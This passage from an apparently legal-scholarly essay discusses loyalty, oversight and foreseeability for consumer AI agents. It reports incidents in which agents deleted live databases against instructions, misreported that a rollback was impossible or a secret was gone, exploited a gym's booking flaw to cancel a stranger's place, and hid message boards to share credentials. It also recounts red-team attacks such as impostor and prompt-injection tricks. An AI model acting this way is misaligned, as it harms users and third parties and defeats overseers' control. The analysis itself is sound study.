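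This would help with overreach and some mistakes, but a disloyal booking for $290 would still pass the check. The Stanford group also found that the draft does not require providers to adopt NIST's standard and recommends making adoption a condition of registration.

### Loyalty and honest mistakes

A duty of loyalty alone would not cover an agent that misreads a date or deletes a family album, because no company gains from the error. Warner's bill covers such mistakes only by adding duties to take care and follow directions. Lange likewise treats them mainly under the duty of care, which includes a duty to investigate. A company breaches this duty if it could find a pattern of harm in its data but does not look, even if it could not have prevented the harm.

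However, some mistakes can become disloyalty. Suppose an operator learns from its records that its agent often books one night too many, and the operator earns $8 in commission on each extra night. The fault may have been innocent at first, but if the operator leaves it in place to keep the commission, it has put its own interests ahead of the user's. Lange makes a similar point about companies that train systems to satisfy users. Using a misleading measure of satisfaction may start as incompetence, but it becomes disloyalty if the company knows the measure is misleading and keeps it because a correction would reduce engagement.

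Loyalty would have helped little in the Alice case, because neither Y nor the developer profited from the break-in. Ignoring Alice's instruction to ask first would breach Warner's duty to follow directions, but the main victims were other people.

### When the user's wish harms someone else

Human fiduciaries do not have to do everything their clients want. A lawyer, for example, may not help a client commit fraud. A duty of loyalty for agents would presumably have the same limit. Warner's draft would let platforms block agents that repeatedly facilitate fraud, and would give an agent no more access to a platform than its user has.

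Lawful but inconsiderate requests are harder. A user might ask an agent to reserve tables at six restaurants and cancel five of them an hour before dinner. This benefits the user and may be legal, but it costs the restaurants money. Loyalty gives the agent a reason to comply, so any reason to refuse has to come from elsewhere, such as the restaurants' booking rules or limits the operator sets to protect outsiders. The draft takes this approach for large platforms, which could limit how often agents send requests and charge for heavy use. The clinic whose website failed under thousands of requests would probably be too small to benefit.

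### Loyalty to millions of users

A law firm can turn away a client whose interests conflict with another client's, but a company with millions of users cannot easily do this. If 10,000 users ask their agents for tickets to the same concert and 500 seats remain, the company cannot get everyone a ticket. Lange's theory covers the company's relationship with each user but not conflicts between users, which Lange leaves for later work.

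The company could still be loyal in a more limited sense. It could process requests in the order they arrived or hold a lottery, and it could refuse to sell priority unless it first told the people who would lose their place. Each user would then have a fair chance, although 9,500 would go without a ticket if each wanted one seat.

Negotiations are more difficult. Suppose a Muse user wants to sell a bicycle for at least $200, and another Muse user is willing to pay up to $300. Every extra dollar for the seller comes from the buyer, and Meta runs the agents on both sides. A human agent who represents both parties generally needs informed consent from each. Meta could ask for that consent and also prevent either agent from learning the other user's limit. The Stanford group's rule on data supports this approach, since it would forbid using one person's information to benefit another without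 consent. If the agents then settled on $250, neither user could reasonably complain of disloyalty, though each might have hoped for a better price.

### How to detect disloyal steering

A single booking shows very little about whether an agent is loyal. Goodman warns that an agent's plausible but mistaken guess about what a user wants may be difficult to tell apart from favouritism. An agent that books a $300 room instead of a $220 one may have wrongly inferred that the user likes large rooms. The agent's written reasoning is not reliable enough to show which explanation is correct.

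A large number of bookings is more informative than a single one, because honest errors should sometimes favour hotels that pay no commission, while steering would consistently favour those that do. An auditor could give an agent the same 1,000 requests twice, once with the commissions in place and once without. If the agent chose affiliated hotels 60% of the time with commissions and 40% without, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance, since random variation would rarely produce a gap of more than about four percentage points.

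This test requires the company's cooperation, because an outsider cannot switch off the commissions. It could also miss a preference that the model learned in training and kept after the commissions were removed. An outsider could compare the agent's choices with an independent ranking of hotels, but a difference would be harder to interpret, because affiliated hotels might supply clearer listings or write their pages to appeal to AI agents. Davis Wright Tremaine expects sellers to try to appeal to agents in this way, and thinks it will be hard to separate legitimate persuasion from interference.

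If steering costs a million people $15 each, the total loss is $15 million, but no single user has much reason to pay for such tests. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore doubt that private lawsuits could enforce the duty, and they want companies to report serious incidents to the FTC. Goodman questions how independent the FTC would be, because the Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* allows the president to fire its commissioners. The certification bodies in Warner's draft could run regular tests instead. The draft bars any body that is owned by a single provider or platform or gets most of its revenue from one, but a certifier could still depend on fees from the industry as a whole.

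## Can ordinary users understand and supervise an agent?

A user sees a single result, such as a booking, and has to decide whether it looks right, without an auditor's ability to run the same request a thousand times. Companies that make users responsible in their terms of use, or that rely on warnings and approval screens, assume that users can do this. The user would have to know what the agent may do, notice when it goes wrong, judge its requests for approval, and find any mistakes it left behind. Researchers have studied all of these tasks, but mostly with programmers and employees of technology companies, who are probably better at them than most consumers.

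### What users think they have permitted

People can understand a simple permission. *OAuthHub* (2026) describes a survey about Zoom, Uber and Notability, three apps that ask for access to data in a person's other accounts. Between 91% and 97% of participants understood that agreeing would give the app full access to that data. Because an app has a fixed set of functions, someone who gives Zoom access to a calendar can also roughly guess what it will do there. It is harder to guess what an agent would do with the same access, since it might move a meeting, accept an invitation or tell a hotel when the user is free.

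In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people online to teach an imaginary assistant which personal data it could share in matters such as health and finance. Participants often allowed too much or too little. An assistant that applies permissions automatically may repeat such a mistake in later situations the user hasn't thought about. The participants were not sharing real data, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own.

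Web agent users seem to have only a vague idea of what happens to their data. Many of those interviewed for *PrivWeb* (2025) didn't clearly understand what the agent collected or shared, and some worried that it could gather everything in their browser. Software practitioners have a similar problem. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which combines interviews with a survey, they understand agents mainly through what they can see. They also want to know whether an action matches what they asked for and whether they can undo it, which they can't learn from a permission such as "may send email".

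Even users who remember every permission may not know which actions an agent will take without asking. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examines five commercial agents and finds that their only alternative to constant requests is usually an AI check that decides which actions to allow. Users cannot always control that check.

### Watching an agent at work

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had people supervise an agent on mock websites containing 16 kinds of "dark pattern". Dark patterns are designs that trick or push people into a choice, such as a consent box that is already ticked. In 14 of the 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the trick when they were supervising the agent.

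Many participants avoided the manipulation without noticing it, because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. Stopping is safe, but it leaves the user to finish the task. Participants also noticed less on the page when supervising. When asked about dark patterns, 66% of their answers were "no" while supervising, compared with 59% while working alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected, and 13 said they had to guess why it had made its choices.

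It may be easier to prevent a bad action than to catch it on the screen. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent with 48 participants on live websites. The agent took fewer problematic actions when supervision was built around a plan, but planning did not help people as much with intervening once such an action was visible. The 17 experienced programmers interviewed by Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* already set limits beforehand and planned with the agent, in addition to monitoring it and reviewing its work. But a consumer ordering groceries through an agent may not know which limits are worth setting.

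The most detailed experiment on missed errors also used programmers. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who knew Python an agent to write the code for six short tasks each. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it had a fault that the automatic checks detected, and in the other two it had a fault that the checks missed. The instructions warned participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

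Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden faults, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures, they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults, and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

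Consumers would do worse than these programmers at finding a fault in code, but most will never have to. They can tell when an agent has ordered a pepperoni pizza instead of a vegetarian one. The experiment is a better guide to tasks where only someone with specialist knowledge would notice a mistake, such as filling in a tax form or changing a computer's security settings.

Some products also give users little chance to step in. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. With five of them, users could not easily intervene or redirect the agent until it had finished. Four had no documented way to stop the agent.

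### Approving by habit

A confirmation solves part of this problem by telling the user when to look. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. This does not prove that they are careless, since a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

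A better test is to plant a request that nobody should approve. Anthropic hired a research vendor to run a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" many times gradually stop paying attention. At the study's average rate, someone who received one dangerous request a month would approve about ten a year.

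Anthropic had a reason to publish an unflattering result about human approval, because it was replacing most of these requests with an automated check. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful than usual. But they were professionals who knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. The result is hard to apply to consumers, who might do better or worse. Few consumers could recognise a dangerous command, but "Pay $900 for this television?" is much easier to understand than a line of code.

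The number and type of requests seem to affect how carefully users review them. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. The difference suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't show that they catch more of the dangerous ones, because plans also give people more to disagree with.

Many users also reduce how often an agent asks for their approval. About half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule letting some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off. *Let the Agent Do It?* finds that practitioners' monitoring depends on trust, time and fatigue. One person told Dissanayake and colleagues, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

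Approving an agent's action without checking it carefully is often reasonable. If an agent has handled 200 shopping orders correctly, checking the next one carefully is probably a poor use of time. But a good record with groceries is weak evidence that the agent will handle a mortgage application well, and the approval button may look the same for both.

### Finding the mistake afterwards

Users who miss an error as it happens could still find it in the agent's record. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) tested this in three studies of 12 people each, using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. The participants in the first two studies worked for a large technology company and were somewhat familiar with agents.

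In the first study, participants ran several errands at once with the agent. One of nine pizza orders was wrong, as were five of ten searches for tuna recipes. The hardest task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of twelve answers were wrong. In six cases the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

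In the failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three items added to the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket contained two. A log written by the model can be wrong in the same way as its other output, so a receipt from the shop would have been better evidence.

The second study compared summaries of an agent's finished work. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. The comparison is rough because each type of summary was tested on different tasks.

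Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a new interface around requirements and assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. With only 12 participants, the study could have been too small to detect a modest gain in accuracy. Still, a display that makes people more confident in wrong answers could be worse than none if they would otherwise have checked another source.

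Some of an agent's most important choices may not look like actions. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to look at the right moment. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) treats hidden assumptions like this one, along with departures from the user's instructions, as a separate problem. It tests whether monitoring software can find them and point the user to the evidence.

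Consumers have one advantage over people checking an agent's research or code, because they eventually see many of the mistakes, such as the wrong pizza at the door or a duplicate payment on a bank statement. But a passport number sent to the wrong company may leave no sign until someone misuses it. Users therefore depend most on the record of the agent's actions for the harms that are hardest to reverse.

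### A warning addressed to people who understand it

In late 2025 Microsoft began testing features that let AI agents use apps and files on a Windows computer. The features were off by default, and Microsoft advised users to "only enable this feature if you understand the security implications", as quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft has issued an urgent warning to Windows 11 users*. *Enable or Disable Experimental Agentic Features in Windows 11* reproduces the notice, in which that sentence refers to implications described on the same page.

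Those implications were serious. A later version of Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) explains that agents may produce unexpected outputs, and that a prompt injection could lead one to steal data or install malware. It also softens the advice by dropping the condition and saying only that users should read the information and understand the implications.

For someone who does not know what prompt injection is, the original sentence was clear and useful advice to leave the feature off, and the default setting made that easy. But people are poor judges of whether they understand something, as the confident programmers in the Python study showed, and a person who wants an agent to sort their files has a strong incentive to decide that they understand enough.

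The notice was much less helpful to someone who had decided to go ahead. It did not give the probability of an attack or identify which tasks were riskier. Slashdot's *Microsoft Warns Its Windows AI Feature Brings Data Theft and Malware Risks* quotes a journalist who asked Microsoft how users should protect themselves. The company declined to provide details. A more practical warning might have included advice to move tax records out of the Documents folder before letting an agent read websites and files in the same session.

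Microsoft was addressing people who had volunteered to test unfinished software, and it improved the controls soon afterwards. Agents could ask for access to six personal folders, including Documents and Pictures, and in newer test versions users could choose for each agent whether to always allow access, be asked every time, or refuse. Cautious users could therefore limit what each agent can reach. But Microsoft's page also says that, as a principle, users approve all requests for their data and all actions an agent takes, which would expose them to approval fatigue if agents asked often.

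### What companies disclose

Microsoft could not easily have given users an error rate, because the industry publishes little about how its agents perform. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight types of safety information on each of 30 agents and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. For 25 agents, the company disclosed no results from its own safety tests, and 23 had no information about outside testing. Only four agents had a safety report about the agent itself rather than the model inside it. Nine had published capability scores.

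The distinction between model and agent matters to users because the same model may be fairly safe in a chat window but dangerous with a browser and a saved password. Companies also differed widely in how much information they published. Anthropic had published all eight types for Claude Code, while Moonshot AI and Manus had each published one for their agents.

The Index records what companies publish, so a company with an empty entry may still have run tests. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, and they finished collecting information before Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots existed. Many of the 30 products are meant for businesses, which may receive safety information privately.

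Few consumers would read a safety report even if every company published one, but journalists and consumer organisations could turn the test results into comparisons that people do read. Car buyers, for example, rely on crash ratings without studying the crash tests. At present, someone who wants to know which of two shopping agents makes fewer wrong purchases usually can't find such a comparison.

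### Children, older people and agents that someone else set up

There is very little direct evidence about children and older people, who may need the most protection. The participants in the Python study were between 19 and 35, and none of these experiments was designed to test either group. The two groups may also have different difficulties. A ten-year-old may operate an agent easily but not know that $200 is too much for a pair of headphones. A retired accountant may know this but struggle to find the agent's spending limit in the settings. A simpler settings page would help the accountant, but the child probably needs a limit that somebody else controls.

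Age is also a crude guide to who is vulnerable. A rule for agents could make the same exception for vulnerable users as Britain's scam reimbursement rules do, without assuming that everyone over 70 needs it.

When a relative sets up the agent, the knowledge needed to supervise it is divided between two people. Suppose a woman installs a shopping agent for her father and lets it reorder household goods. She has read the warnings and chosen the permissions, but he receives the confirmation requests. If the agent asks him to approve a $64 monthly delivery that nobody requested, he may assume that his daughter arranged it. She would recognise the mistake if the request also went to her.

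The Windows setting could create the same division on a shared computer. Only an administrator can turn on the agent features, but doing so turns them on for every user. For example, a parent may read the security notice, while the files belong to a teenager who has never seen it. The newer consent screens reduce this problem if the teenager understands them.

Employees may have even less say. Anthropic lets a company's administrators fix the default approval setting for all staff, and the healthcare company Garner Health made automated approval the default for its 550 employees. An employer can train its staff and hire specialists to choose the settings, so this could well be safer than letting each person choose. But it would be unfair for the employer to discipline someone for an action the agent took under settings they could not change.

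### Practice and better design

People may get better at supervising agents as they get used to them, just as many people learned to bank online. The Python study provides some evidence for this. Participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the next three, and the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. The order of the two sets varied between participants, so an easier second set does not explain the improvement.

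However, the effect of seeing a failure may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after an obvious one, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group contained only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain, but a drop is consistent with interviews in which people described relaxing once an agent starts to do well.

Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code in ordinary work found that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. This share rises to over 40% among people with at least 750 sessions, while interruptions rise from 5% of turns to about 9%, according to a summary by jc-aiwiki. Experienced users seem to stop approving every action and instead intervene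 when something looks wrong.

That could be a better way to supervise, but the study measured how often people interrupted, not whether they interrupted at the right moments. People who use a tool 750 times may also differ from those who give up after ten. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reproduced in The Greek Courier, adds that Claude Code required approval for each action by default, so part of the change may reflect users adjusting the settings to their preferences. The users were also mostly doing programming work, which gives them much more practice than someone who books two holidays a year.

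Better design has helped in that reviewing a plan reduced the number of bad actions, and a clearer summary helped people find errors faster. A harder problem is that supervision may get worse as agents improve. If an agent makes one mistake in ten errands, its user will expect mistakes and look for them. If it makes one in 1,000, the user will have approved hundreds of correct actions before the wrong one appears. The better agent could still do much less harm overall, but human approval would do less to prevent it.

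### Blaming the nearest human

When supervision of this kind fails, the blame often falls on the nearest human, who may have had very little control over what went wrong. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. By taking the blame, the operator protects the technology and the company behind it.

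One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to take over suddenly in confusing conditions, after automation had left them with little practice in flying by hand at that altitude. People made real mistakes in both cases, but Elish argues that accounts centred on human error divert attention from the designers and managers who made those mistakes likely.

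Users of AI agents could easily end up in the same position. OpenAI's terms for Dots require them to supervise software that works while they are asleep. A record that someone clicked "approve" looks like proof of consent, even if they were answering the sixtieth request that day. Tang and colleagues warn that unless the law assigns responsibility in advance, it falls by default on the end users who are least able to manage the risk.

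The comparison has limits. A pilot is a trained employee, while a consumer has usually chosen the agent and can stop using it. Elish also explains how blame can fall on the wrong person, but does not determine who should pay. Some users really are in control, such as the buyer who reads and approves the request for a $900 television.

According to a Social Science Research Council primer based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, effective oversight requires people to know enough about what a system can do, see enough of what it is doing, have meaningful control over it, and be able to intervene in time. The television buyer meets all four conditions, but Alice, who was asleep when her agent broke into a cloud provider, met none of the last three. The only control she had tried to keep was her instruction that the agent ask first.

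## How often agents exceed their instructions, and whether it can be foreseen

The Australian gym case closely resembles Alice's and became news in August 2026, a few months after the Singapore group discussed hers. Andrew Bird asked his agent to book him a place in a popular morning class at his gym. *AI agent hacks gym booking system while trying to get its user a spot* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the agent was OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, running on Anthropic's Claude. The agent found a flaw in the gym's booking software and reserved classes far beyond the normal booking window (accounts differ on whether this was weeks or months).

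Bird then asked the agent to move him up a waiting list. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the agent discovered that the software let one customer cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger from the list. The day after the story broke, the Australian Signals Directorate, the government agency responsible for cyber security, issued a statement noting that Bird had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it (ASD, 2026).

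The loss was much smaller than in Alice's case, and the gym's software lacked a basic check, whereas the cloud provider Z had the usual security. There was also no equivalent of Y, because Bird ran the agent himself. Men's Fitness identifies him as head of AI at Affinda, an Australian technology company. If the agent went further than someone with his knowledge of AI expected, a user like Alice could hardly have foreseen such behavior.

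ASD advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Booking a gym class is a very low-risk task, so this advice would not have prevented the incident. ASD also recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, especially when they may affect other people. That could have helped if the approval request had made clear that the step would cancel another customer's place.

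### Deleted databases and files

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was trying out Replit, a service whose agent writes software. He had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was not to change anything, but it deleted the company's live database. The agent then told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data anyway.

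The false advice could have done more damage than the deletion, since a less experienced user might have believed it and given up. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent said it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. A model's account of its own behaviour is poor evidence of what went wrong. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. NDTV reports that Masad promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, and Replit began separating test databases from live ones.

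Nine months later, an agent deleted another live database. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, was using the coding agent Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent misused a credential with very broad access, and a single command erased both the database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to read the command and intervene.

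The founder, Jer Crane, described 30 hours of disruption. Crane and Railway, which hosted the database, say the data has since been restored, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. The rental companies that relied on PocketOS had no say in its choice of agent.

A few days after the Replit incident, Vanlightly came across a smaller case, with losses closer to what a home user might face. Anurag Gupta wrote that Gemini CLI, a Google agent controlled by typed commands, had deleted his files while he was casually trying it out.

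These cases probably give a distorted picture of who gets hurt. Lemkin, Crane and Bird all work in technology and could tell what their agents had done. Crane's post about PocketOS drew more than 6.8 million views. Someone who loses a folder of holiday photographs may not realise that an agent deleted it, and is unlikely to make the news.

### What a developer missed in its own systems

Developers can also be slow to notice what their own agents are doing. OpenAI's agents spent weeks exploiting the company's testing systems before they broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, according to Axios. They found a way to leave messages for later agents and used it to exchange login details and methods of attack. OpenAI's researchers wiped this message board while dealing with a server outage, without knowing it existed, and the agents had another one within two days.

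The researchers discovered both message boards only when they later analysed the agents' behaviour. A consumer usually sees only the result of an errand and has no research team to analyse how the agent carried it out. If an agent sent a false message to a stranger, no charge would appear on a card and no file would go missing, so the user might learn of it only from a complaint. But the stranger might not know that an agent had sent the message, let alone whose agent it was.

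### From incidents to rates

Incidents show what agents can do but not how often they do it, because nobody counts the errands that went well. A useful rate also has to count only the steps that the user would have rejected. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave a broader description when he told PBS that agents may "go rogue" when they take actions their instructions did not explicitly outline. Read literally, this would include nearly every useful errand, since the user leaves most of the steps to the agent.

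Laboratory tests can put an agent in a situation where it could exceed its instructions and record how often it does. To imitate the PocketOS incident, for example, a tester could leave a powerful credential within the agent's reach, set a task that does not require it, and count the runs in which the agent uses the credential. Users seldom see such results. For most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, the companies had published nothing from their own safety tests.

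#### From the laboratory to the home

Even a published rate would not be the chance that an agent overreaches on an errand at home, because a test of this kind is full of opportunities to overreach and most shopping trips offer few. The rate at home is the share of errands that present an opportunity multiplied by the share of opportunities the agent takes. Suppose one errand in 200 involves a locked page or a stray password that the agent could misuse. An agent that misused them 3% of the time would overreach about once in 6,700 errands, and one that misused them 40% of the time would overreach about once in 500. These figures are all invented. A laboratory could measure how often an agent takes an opportunity, but it could not measure how often opportunities arise at home with a test that presents one every time. Laboratory rates could also be too low if a model behaves better when it treats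 a situation as a test.

Very rare failures are hard to measure. If an agent completes 300 independent test errands without a serious failure, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take roughly 30,000 clean runs. Y could therefore test its agent in good faith for months, see nothing like a break-in, and still have little basis for assuming that none would happen among a million users.

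### Twenty researchers and six agents

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, looked for failures without trying to count them. They set up six OpenClaw agents on separate virtual machines. Each had email, storage and access to the chat service Discord, and could run any command on its machine. Four agents used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

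In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent told it a secret by email and later asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it reset its owner's email setup on the machine after the researcher had twice approved the idea. This cut off the agent's own access to the account. It then reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the message on the email provider's website. A home user who relied on such a report would have lost access to email, and the message would still exist.

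Small changes in wording or setting could make an agent less cautious. One agent refused to provide a Social Security number from an email, but disclosed it when the researcher asked for the whole email. Another recognised an impostor who had copied its owner's display name, because the account's ID did not match the owner's. When the impostor opened a new private chat, the agent had no record of the earlier attempt, so it accepted the false identity and deleted its own memory and configuration files.

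Some failures required little deception. When a researcher asked an agent to keep checking a file, it started two background programs with no stopping point and reported that the setup was complete. Two agents asked to respond to each other's messages kept going for at least nine days. A user who pays by the amount of text an agent processes could keep paying for a task they thought had finished.

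The agents also refused many requests. One refused more than 14 variations of an attack that used fake administrator commands, and another would not alter stored emails, although it could have. The agents were free to act on their own but rarely did, and usually asked for detailed instructions. Most of the serious breaches involved agents that ran on Kimi, but the researchers did not give every agent the same challenges, so this is not a fair comparison of the two models.

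Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate failure rates. Their agents had unusually broad access and ran on early-stage software, and most of the people talking to the agents were looking for weaknesses. A shopping agent with one card and a spending limit would give such people far fewer opportunities. However, anyone can email a user whose agent reads incoming mail, so some agents will face similar pressure even though their users did not invite it.

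The study also separates failures that better engineering could probably fix, such as the agent's lack of a private workspace, from deeper ones, such as prompt injection and the impostor's trick with the display name. Those two attacks exploit the model's inability to tell instructions from other text, and adding an identity check would not remove that weakness. The agents also took actions that require a good sense of their own limits, such as installing software, yet could not reliably recognise when to hand a task back to their owner. A company that releases an agent despite knowing about such a weakness will find it hard to argue later that it could not have foreseen the resulting harm.

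### Risk, type of harm and manner of harm

Whether an event was foreseeable depends on how precisely one describes it. In the gym incident, anyone who builds agents could have foreseen the broad risk that the agent might do something its user did not want. A narrower description gives the type of harm, that another customer might lose a booking. Perhaps nobody foresaw the exact manner, that the agent would notice a missing check in the software and cancel a stranger's reservation.

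As the Singapore group noted, courts usually ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable. In the British case *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left a manhole open in an Edinburgh street, with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but it was foreseeable that a lamp could burn a child, and the House of Lords held that this was enough to make the defendant liable.

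This is a sensible compromise. A test based on the exact manner of the accident would excuse almost every defendant, because every accident is unique when described in enough detail, while a test that required only some risk of some harm would excuse almost none.

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) explains that foreseeability can matter at three stages of a negligence claim in the United States. A judge decides whether the defendant owed a duty of care. A jury then usually decides whether the defendant breached that duty, and whether the breach was a "proximate cause" of the injury, meaning it was closely enough connected to the injury.

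To decide breach, the jury considers the dangers the conduct created. Abungu borrows an example of two friends who drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they were equally careless because they exposed other people to the same dangers. To decide proximate cause, the jury asks whether the injury was of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk. The claim can still fail if the harm came about through an unexpected chain of events, or if the victim was not among the people the defendant could have expected to endanger.

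The stranger on the gym's waiting list was competing with Bird for the same places, so they were an obvious potential victim of an agent that tried too hard to get one. The people whose documents leaked from Z had no connection to Alice's class, so their claims are harder to make.

Much of the argument in court would be about how to describe what the agent did. Z could say that an agent with internet access had entered a computer system without permission. Y could say that an assistant booking a class had broken into a cloud provider during a midnight maintenance outage. Both descriptions would be true, and judges could reasonably disagree about which to use.

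### Unpredictability as a design choice

Y's own terms warned that the agent might take unexpected actions, so Y cannot easily claim that it had no idea this might happen. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, whose work Abungu discusses, would hold developers liable if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if the specific harm was unexpected. Herbosch takes a similar view.

Abungu gives another reason for the law to lean towards the victim. Engineers simplify a problem by deciding what to leave out. The designer of a coffee machine, for example, plans how water and beans become coffee, but not where the beans come from. Abungu argues that AI developers similarly leave out explainability and predictability when they choose large neural networks over simpler models whose decisions people can follow. They also choose to set a goal and let the model work out how to reach it.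 Abungu concludes that developers should therefore not be able to use the resulting unpredictability as a defence.

One objection is that unpredictability is inherent in the technology. Abungu replies that developers still chose the technology, usually because it performs better. That reply is less convincing for AI agents than for software that scores loan applications. A bank could score loans with a simple set of rules instead, but no such rules could plan a holiday from a one-sentence request. Developers who rejected unpredictable technology may therefore be unable to build a general-purpose agent at all.

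Companies can choose how much freedom to give an agent. Shapira and colleagues emphasise that an agent's autonomy is a design decision separate from its capability. Y could have used the same model and required approval before the agent entered any new system. Abungu's argument is stronger for decisions like this one than for the choice of a neural network.

Abungu also considers the defence that the whole industry builds AI this way. American courts have long held that a common practice can still be careless. Developers could point to their research on making models easier to interpret, but Abungu sees this as an attempt to fix a problem after putting performance first.

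#### A broader duty of care

Abungu proposes a fairly narrow change. American states differ in how they decide whether a duty exists. Some, such as Oregon, effectively presume at this stage that harm was foreseeable. Others, such as Iowa, start with a presumption but let policy reasons override it. In states such as New York, judges look closely at the facts of each case and can dismiss a claim before it reaches a jury.

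Abungu proposes that judges in this last group treat any personal injury as foreseeable if it results from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of a developer's autonomous agent. Under the proposal, states that start with a presumption would set it aside only in extraordinary cases, such as those involving national security. Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list for surgery, and the patient dies. The family would not have to show that the developer could have predicted this error. They would still have to persuade a jury that the developer had been careless and that its carelessness was closely enough connected to the death.

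The proposal covers only personal injury, because tort law gives people's bodies and minds more protection than their money. It could help someone burned when an agent turned on a stove overnight. It would not cover Bird's stranger, PocketOS or most of the losses in Alice's case. The argument about design choices, unlike the one about the special importance of the body, applies equally well to a deleted database.

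### Whether any limit remains

If companies can foresee that agents will do unforeseen things, a victim could call any harm an agent causes foreseeable. Foreseeability would no longer limit liability, and negligence would come close to strict liability. The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating make a related objection to removing foreseeability from the question of duty. They argue that liability for harms nobody could foresee is unlikely to make anyone more careful, since people cannot take precautions against what they cannot imagine.

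Abungu answers that foreseeability would still matter at the later stages, where a careful developer could win. The threat of liability might also encourage general precautions, such as using more transparent models. This answers the objection to Abungu's own proposal, but not to the broader claim that a general awareness of unpredictability should be enough at every stage.

A better limit is to ask which types of harm were already known from incidents and tests when the company released its agent. Courts judge defendants by what they knew or should have known at the time. In early 2025 a company might reasonably have been surprised that a coding agent would erase a live database against instructions. That surprise would be harder to justify by April 2026, when the Replit case had been public for nine months. An operator that releases a booking agent now should expect that the agent may exploit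 a weakness in someone else's website. This approach would still exclude outlandish harms, but companies would have to anticipate more as evidence accumulated.

Foreseeable harm alone does not prove carelessness, because a jury also considers how likely and how serious the harm was, and what precautions were available. If measurements showed that a newer version of an agent overreached far less often than an older one, that would suggest that the company could have prevented much of the overreach. A claimant harmed by the older version would still have to show that the improvement was feasible when the company released that version.

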